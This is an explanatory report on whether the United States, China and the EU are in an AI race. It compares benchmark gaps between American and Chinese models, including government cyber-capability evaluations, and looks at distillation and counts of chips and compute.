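# Who leads in AI among the United States, China and the European Union, and whether calling it a race adds to the danger

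## What an AI race would be and what winning it could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise use their minds for, such as writing, programming, translating or recognising a face in a photograph. The strongest systems come from a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe the two countries as competitors in a race, with the European Union (EU) some way behind. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that the competition isn't a race and isn't worth treating as one.

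That dispute involves both who is ahead and whether describing AI development as a race makes it more dangerous, as Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). These questions need separate answers. A country can be far ahead in a technology without being in a race, if nobody else is hurrying to build it. Describing AI development as a race can also have effects whoever leads. If a legislature drops a testing rule because its members believe China is six months behind, the rule is gone whatever the true gap is.

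### Race, arms race and ordinary competition

An AI race is a competition in which at least two sides are trying to win, each believes that being first, or staying ahead, brings a benefit the others will lack, and each responds to the others' moves. Two countries that don't respond to each other are just modernising at the same time for their own reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes this distinction for military rivalries, separating competition that is "genuinely reciprocal" from "parallel modernization".

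The United States and China fit the description in part. In 2017 China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as the Washington think tank CNAS noted in *Killer Apps* (2019). It is also easy to find examples of one side responding to the other. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

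It is much less clear whether the United States and China are trying to win the same thing. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who took part in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), described American companies as close to obsessed with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human (definitions vary). He said the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. R. David Edelman of MIT agreed about the goals but thought the idea of a race was more deeply rooted in China than in the United States. He sees the American version mostly as a justification for policies already chosen.

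Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which doesn't look like the behaviour of a government consistently trying to win. These are expert interpretations of public behaviour, which might not reveal a secret programme.

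"Arms race" is a narrower term for rival states building up military capability in response to one another. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) takes a measurable test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under Wallace's definition, two or more states raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally grows about 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. The Anglo-German naval build-up before 1914 is a classic case.

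Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but they don't meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Wallace's test uses growth in total military spending, so doubling the Pentagon's AI research in a single year would have added only about 0.7 percentage points to that growth, far too little to raise it from 5% to 10%. The estimate is old, and it is rough because AI systems can't be counted the way ships can, but in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

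A weakness of the spending test is that money outside defence budgets may still add to military strength. A model that finds programming errors for a bank, for example, can also find them in another country's power grid. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) shares Scharre's premise that AI is more like electricity than a weapon, but concludes that there will be many AI arms races, as states adapt private companies' algorithms to particular military tasks.

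Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, gave an example by asking what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than humans, even if they decided badly. A state can face the choice of whether to do the same without a surge in spending.

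Ordinary economic competition is less demanding than either kind of race, because companies are after profit and several can make money at once, including the one in second place. Toyota and Volkswagen have competed for decades, and nobody expects a final winner. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* puts AI largely in this category and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success.

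Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says this framing assumes two players, one winner, and gains for the winner at the loser's expense. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says it has dominated debates about governing AI since 2022. People can apply the framing to any of the competitions above, including ones it doesn't fit.

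### Who is competing, and with what

The United States and China each have several AI developers. In the United States, private companies build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chan describes a race among them to reach AGI first. China's developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and Edelman describes the Chinese government as working in partnership with them.

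The EU's 27 member states have a shared market with common laws, including the AI Act of 2024, but their governments keep their own armed forces and control most public spending, so nobody can direct a European AI effort in the way that Washington or Beijing could direct a national one. Writers in this debate often include Britain in "Europe", although it left the EU in 2020. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), says Europe has one "OK" model (presumably that of Mistral AI, a Paris company) but is "not in the running". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) counts much of Europe, along with Japan, India and Canada, among the "middle powers", advanced economies that depend on the two leaders for access to the best systems.

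These companies compete to build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given date, and a model does not keep that label for long. Training and running one takes compute, or processing power, usually counted in chips or arithmetic operations. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer.

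An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. Edelman compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe, though the recipe for many so-called open models is incomplete because the developer doesn't disclose the training data. A European firm that depends on a closed American model can lose access if Washington decides to cut it off. If the firm uses a Chinese open-weight model instead, it can run its own copy but worries about hidden security flaws.

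Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms, governments and people. A country can build excellent models but be slow to adopt them, or adopt AI quickly without building excellent models itself.

### Six possible finish lines

People who talk about winning rarely say what would count. At least six answers are in circulation.

- Having the most capable model. This lead can change hands in a month, and whoever holds it has to keep winning it.
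- Reaching AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, as Rendall and colleagues report, recommended that the American government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for the purpose.
- Military superiority, through better cyberattacks, better planning or more capable weapons.
- The widest use at home. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* describes China's strategy as "diffusion-forward": the question in Beijing is how quickly AI can enter production. Edelman's version is that while Americans look for benchmarks, the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor".
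- The largest share of world markets. AI Frontiers likens this to securing oil supplies rather than building nuclear weapons.
- Setting the rules. The authors of the Action Plan expected that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards. The EU has tried to do it by legislation, and a great power can also do it by attaching conditions to exports, which draws other countries into its sphere of influence.

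A government can't pursue all of these goals at full strength. Restricting access to the best models and tracking every chip makes sense if AI is mainly a weapon, but it gives the market to competitors if AI is mainly an export. AI Frontiers found both American and Chinese policy-makers undecided between restricting AI and exporting it in mid-2025.

A hypothetical but fairly realistic case shows how the leader can differ from one measure to another. An American company releases the world's strongest model in January. In July a Chinese company matches it with an open-weight model at a twentieth of the price. (AI Frontiers put the lag of the leading open models at roughly half a year in 2025, and Edelman put the relative cost at 5% in 2026.) By the following winter the American company has a new model and leads again on capability. Chinese factories have adopted the cheap model faster than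 American factories have adopted any model, so China leads on use at home. Most users abroad have also chosen the cheap model, but the American company earns more from its customers, so who leads on world markets depends on whether one counts users or revenue. Both companies must comply with European law to sell in Paris or Warsaw, which counts in the EU's favor on rules. Nobody has won the race to AGI, and outsiders can't tell who has the better military systems.

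Something similar happened with 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Edelman, who worked on the subject in the Obama administration, recalled that the United States rolled out 5G widely, but its national security officials despaired because the hardware came from abroad. CEPA warns that AI can be measured in so many ways that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

### Whether anyone can win

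Furman, speaking in September 2026, rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. He compares the frontier laboratories to carmakers raising their top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but 100 is fast enough for everyone else. The contest may come to matter to fewer and fewer users, those who need the very best.

Furman thinks being ahead matters in cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system "just may not work" because what counts is one side's capability relative to its rival's. The location of the frontier also decides whose shareholders get rich. For the economy as a whole, he expects the use of AI in jobs to matter much more than which country got somewhere first. He also sees little sign of the network effects that made earlier internet companies so hard to displace. People joined Facebook because their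 friends were on it, but someone can use Claude while a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching is easy. Furman accepts that there is a competition (he speaks of "constantly racing"), and in cybersecurity it would still meet the definition of a race, but he argues that for most purposes winning brings a small benefit that doesn't last.

Arbel and Tokson supply the history behind that last point. The space race had a clear finish in the Moon landing, but AI companies have overtaken or caught up with one another. Google developed the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and published it in 2017, but OpenAI later overtook it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, without disclosing the method. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, helped by knowing that it could be done. Leads in some technologies,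 such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades, which Arbel and Tokson attribute to factories, capital and know-how that rivals can't get from a paper. Because AI runs on chips, a lead in compute may well last longer than a lead in ideas.

The opposing view is that AGI, or something soon after it, would be a true finish line. AI able to do most intellectual work could do AI research, so each generation of systems would help build a better one, faster than the last. A lead of a few months could then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for a single actor to dominate all others. Carl Shulman (2011) wrote that a lead in AI might become "overwhelming military advantage" and so push states into an arms race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe how states might race for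 AI that could automate labour and dominate rivals militarily. Rendall and colleagues also take the possibility seriously, and regard a race towards it as a grave mistake.

Much depends on how fast AI would improve. Arbel and Tokson object that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, when returns in technology usually diminish and chips and electricity run short. Even steady exponential growth wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't widen the lead. If two countries improve at the same exponential rate and one starts six months behind, it stays six months behind. The ratio between their systems also stays fixed, at 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, the leader is always twice as good, on whatever scale is doubling. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lag stays at six, the leader is 64 times as good. A column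 in Mint, *Data-centre slowdown*, guesses that rivals would follow a self-improving model within a month or two, which would cut the ratio to between 2 and 4. AGI would therefore work as a finish line only if progress sped up by more than rivals could shorten the lag, which nobody has yet observed.

Even a large ratio might not amount to dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as a sceptic, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, the first country to develop AGI would face a dangerous world without having won the race.

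Also, probably no one would notice the moment AGI arrived. "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI," said Edelman, who thinks a form of it arguably exists already. Rendall and colleagues mention a few researchers who hold that it does. If they are right, AGI arrived without any country coming to dominate the rest. Those who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage must then have a later point in mind, most plausibly when AI improves itself with little human help.

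## Model tests and how far apart the three stand

Having the most capable model is the easiest of the six finish lines to measure, because anyone with access to two models can give them the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On recent benchmarks that combine several subjects, an American model nearly always comes first. The best Chinese models usually reach the same score four to eight months later. Models from Mistral, the leading European developer, take more than a year.

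Not everyone accepts those figures. In April 2026 several news outlets, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that China had almost caught up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives an American lead of six and a half months and reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has put it at six to nine. Much of the disagreement comes from the different ways people convert test scores into an estimate of the gap.

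### From scores to months

Models saturate most benchmarks within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best models then get nearly everything right, and the test can't separate them. A single benchmark is therefore little use for following models over several years, so Epoch combines many into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Different models take overlapping sets of tests, which allows a statistical fit to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability together. Epoch anchors the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

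Every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in Epoch AI data that run to about December 2025.

For example, Epoch AI gives 157.33 points to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. There are two ways to convert that score into a gap in months.

- **By dates.** The first American model to score at least 157.33 was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.55, which OpenAI released on 5 March. From 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, or 4.4 months.
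- **By points.** The leader in July was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.48, which is 5.15 points more than Kimi K3. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 5.15 points take 0.37 years, which is also 4.4 months.

The two methods stopped agreeing in September, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra and Epoch gave it a score of 167. Kimi K3 was now 9.7 points behind the leader, or 8.3 months at the average rate of 14 points a year. But on the day Astra came out, American models had been ahead of Kimi K3's score for only six months. The points method gives a longer gap because the top score had climbed those 9.7 points faster than average, at about 19 a year. That method is closer to a forecast, since it estimates how long a Chinese developer improving at the average rate would need to reach Astra's level.

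Counting by dates also has a weakness, because new models arrive at intervals and a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came out on 31 March with 149.37 points, nearly eight months after GPT-5, the first American model to score higher. A week later Z.ai, another Beijing developer, released GLM-5.1 with 150.85. That narrowly beat GPT-5, so the first American model above it was Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag fell to 4.6 months. China hadn't gained three months in a week, since the two scores are only 1.5 points apart and Epoch's error ranges for them overlap.

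Kimi K3's range is 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exactly right, the low end gives a lag of about seven months and the high end a lag of less than three. It is therefore hard to support a claim that the gap has changed by a month or two from one release to the next.

Europe's position is clearer because the gap is much larger. As of early August 2026, the highest-scoring Mistral model on Epoch's list is Mistral Medium 3.5, released on 28 April, with 142.5 points. OpenAI's o1 reached that level 16 months before Mistral did, in December 2024, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba reached it nine months before Mistral. Mistral has since released a larger model, Mistral Large 4, which may do better.

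### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which it had chosen before seeing any results. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, though the gap varied greatly from test to test.

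| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
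| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two countries are level on the mathematics tests, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many of the hacking tasks.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam marking, to get a single figure for each model. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

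The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a steady gap, while CAISI's show a widening one. On this model, though, Epoch's figures support CAISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5, the model CAISI matched it with. A better objection is that DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days earlier and scores 151.0, which is a lag of five months.

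In the summer, CAISI tested a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking skills to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested both models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through without help. One network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it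 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the networks because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

The lags below are in months, and those in the first row come from applying the method by dates to Epoch's scores.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
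|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index | 8.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | 6 | not tested |
| CAISI, hacking | no separate figure | 4 | no figure in months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | not tested |
| AISI, simulated network | more than 7 | just under 7 | no figure in months |

Kimi K3 looks like a big step forward on Epoch's index, but it did less well at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, a network attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a test built on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

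AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. It warned that the narrowing might not continue. Two American models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and the Chinese models it tested had only matched American models released before those two.

### How Stanford's gap shrank to 2.7%

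Stanford's AI Index is an annual report on the state of the field. Business Today (2026) reported that the 2026 edition put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and described the performance gap as "effectively closed". Caixin Global (2026) described this as near parity. In May 2023 the gaps were 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

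Frontier models improve so quickly that even a small difference in score can take months to make up. Kimi K3 is 3.2% below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, which amounts to a lag of 4.4 months. GPT-5 came out ten months before Fable 5 and scored less than 8% lower.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, Kimi K3 would be only 0.4% behind, even though the models hadn't changed. Stanford's 2025 edition took its headline gap from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% is also a difference between Arena ratings, it is nearly meaningless as a percentage and shouldn't be compared with the 2023 figures, which are differences in percentage points.

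Kimi K3 leads Arena's ranking for web-page code with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, The Decoder reported. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 2.9% lead means voters would prefer Kimi K3's answer about 57 times in 100. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39% while some American models came close to 90%. The gap is bound to look smaller on Arena's web-page ranking because users there are judging work that many models now do well.

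The same thing happened in October, when The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a record low gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, who compared each country's best score on the LiveBench benchmark, 83.4 for an Anthropic model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Lea called the performance comparable, but DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. Converting the 2.3-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

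Some people think China has caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China is six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The article cites the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, on which Kimi K3 beat every model except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by release dates, Kimi K3 was only about five weeks behind Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was more than four months behind. The two organisations combine different tests, and neither choice is obviously right, but Fedasiuk's conclusion depends heavily on using Artificial Analysis's index.

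Artificial Analysis also changes its index from time to time, so comparing scores from different versions can mislead. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index in September, and Kimi K3 scored 44 in a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited later that month. The best American model, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored 58, which put it 14 points ahead of Kimi K3, though using Kimi K3's July score would make the gap look like one point. Xiaomi put its own open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 46. That score is probably comparable with Claude Opus 5.5's, since both date from after the change. Mistral Large 4 scores about 38, but it's less certain that this score comes from the same version.

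By late November, less than two months after Lea's record low, the top scores were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reports that Chinese models may be slipping to as much as nine months behind.

### What can distort a comparison

Developers' own scores are the least reliable. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months older on the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, but only as good as one eight months older on CAISI's tests. That six-month difference is as large as most estimates of the whole gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for programming, but on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

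One explanation is that questions from public tests leak into the text that developers train on, so a model may have seen the answers. Private tests prevent this. But DeepSeek's model could do worse on them even without a leak, because CAISI's private tests are also among its harder ones. When every model scores above 95%, as in the mathematics tests, the scores can't differ by much. Leaks and difficulty probably both contribute, and CAISI's figures can't separate their effects.

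Test scores also depend on the software around a model. CAISI had to use a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' because it uses different prompts and spending limits. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up to each one. A difference of a few points between two testers' scores may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

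Comparisons that leave out unreleased models make the American lead look smaller than it is. RANE (2026) points out that the ranking that placed Kimi K3 third left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public couldn't use. CAISI tested an early version, Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on the Chrome test, compared with 41% for the best publicly available American model in the same comparison and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, but outsiders know even less about those.

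None of these lags reflects differences in cost. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost as well as performance, but by April 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI found that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus. Opus got further each time, but a cheap model that succeeds occasionally may be good enough. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

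The gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States, although writers often use one for the other. AISI's July study and its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* both compared open-weight models with closed ones, and the earlier report gave a gap of four to eight months. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. It also gave the average gap as 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months, so the problem with converting points to months affects Epoch's own figures too. These comparisons are a tolerable substitute for now because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, and OpenAI and Nvidia have both released open models. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-closed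 gap would vanish, but China would be no closer to the frontier, at least until its developers had studied the model.

### Distillation

Some of China's progress may come from copying stronger models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a model such as Claude, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make small versions that are cheaper to run, but doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

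Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling American models, The Decoder reported. Chinese developers deny such accusations, according to Ahmed. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. An American company can see suspicious accounts asking millions of questions, but it can't see what the people behind them did with the answers. A model that imitates Claude's style isn't proof either, because the internet now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

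If the accusations are true, the lag depends partly on American companies' willingness to sell access, and it would grow if they cut off the copying. A developer that learns mainly from a stronger model can follow it closely but can't overtake it that way. Distillation might also explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Kimi K3 was weakest at hacking, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, which leaves fewer good answers about hacking to copy. But a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern if training a model for long, difficult tasks takes more compute than Moonshot has.

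The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little, so finding that it had done so wouldn't show how much it mattered. He notes that Kimi K3 is a very large model, about as good in practice as one would expect from its size, and that its early score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. If a new campaign of copying had made the difference, one would expect a score above the trend. (Copying that had gone on for years would already be part of it.)

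DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, is better evidence of independent ability, because OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that would have been most useful to copy. Chinese developers can evidently work out some important methods themselves, but it is unknown how far behind they would be without any answers from American models to learn from. For some purposes, such as assessing the harm Kimi K3 could do by breaking into a company's network, it doesn't matter whether the model learned how from Claude.

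## Counts of chips, electricity, money and researchers

A developer needs chips, electricity, money and researchers to build its next model, so counts of these inputs give some idea of future test scores. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China and spends far more on adding to it. China adds electricity generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, and its planned additions are small compared with American ones.

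### Where the sevenfold figure comes from

On 12 November 2026 the technology analyst Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has "roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China". He gave no source, but the number matches Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimated two weeks earlier that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2.

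Epoch AI worked this out from customs records of chips and servers crossing borders and from data on domestic production. To add different chips together, it converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The conversion makes a big difference to China's share, which was 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relayed the results. The American share of new computing power was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, so the ratio for the newest chips is probably above seven.

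Many articles give the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power as 75% and 15%, or five to one. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a list of large computing clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) labels the shares "2025-26 estimates", but they are older than that suggests and match Epoch AI's cluster count for May 2025.

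Counting chips by owner gives a much bigger American lead. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, or about 14 times as much. The 5% appears to leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data only on 30 April 2026. Its middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, out of about 20 million H100-equivalents in the world. Including them would raise China's share to between 8 and 9%, and the five American companies would then own about eight times as much as China.

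*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, instead counts the chips Chinese companies can use, wherever those chips are.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
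| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

That total is about 14% of the world's compute. If Americans could use all the rest, they would have six times as much as China, with a range of three to ten times. A companion article estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models would need and got nearly the same result, but the ranges are so wide that the agreement could be partly luck. Wang's ratio of seven is a reasonable middle figure, though five or eight would be about as easy to defend.

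China can't close the gap with its own chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. American rules ban its sale to China, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make it. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would put Huawei's compute output at about 1% of Nvidia's.

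Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives a higher estimate, that China could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, though it expects memory to limit output. The top of that range is similar to the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025 (6 million), but on ChinaTalk's conversions one Blackwell B200 is worth about three of Huawei's 910C chips. Chinese chips may also perform worse in practice than on paper because their software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

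Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to check one site, a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, all from Huawei chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### Europe's share

The EU's share of under 5% comes from the MUFG chart and has the same weaknesses as the other cluster figures. A count by location also makes Europe look better supplied than it is, because American companies run much of the capacity there. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers had about 15%. That market includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

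The European Commission's main answer is the AI gigafactory, a very large computing centre that companies and governments would pay for together. In 2025 it proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. If all five opened with B200 chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, they would together have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 alone already has.

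Europe may have a reason to own some chips even if it never matches the United States or trains the best model. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

### Export controls since 2022

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance thresholds, and companies need a licence to send China chips above them. The limits on equipment make it harder for China to produce substitutes. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, struggles to get beyond a generation of manufacturing that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, passed long ago.

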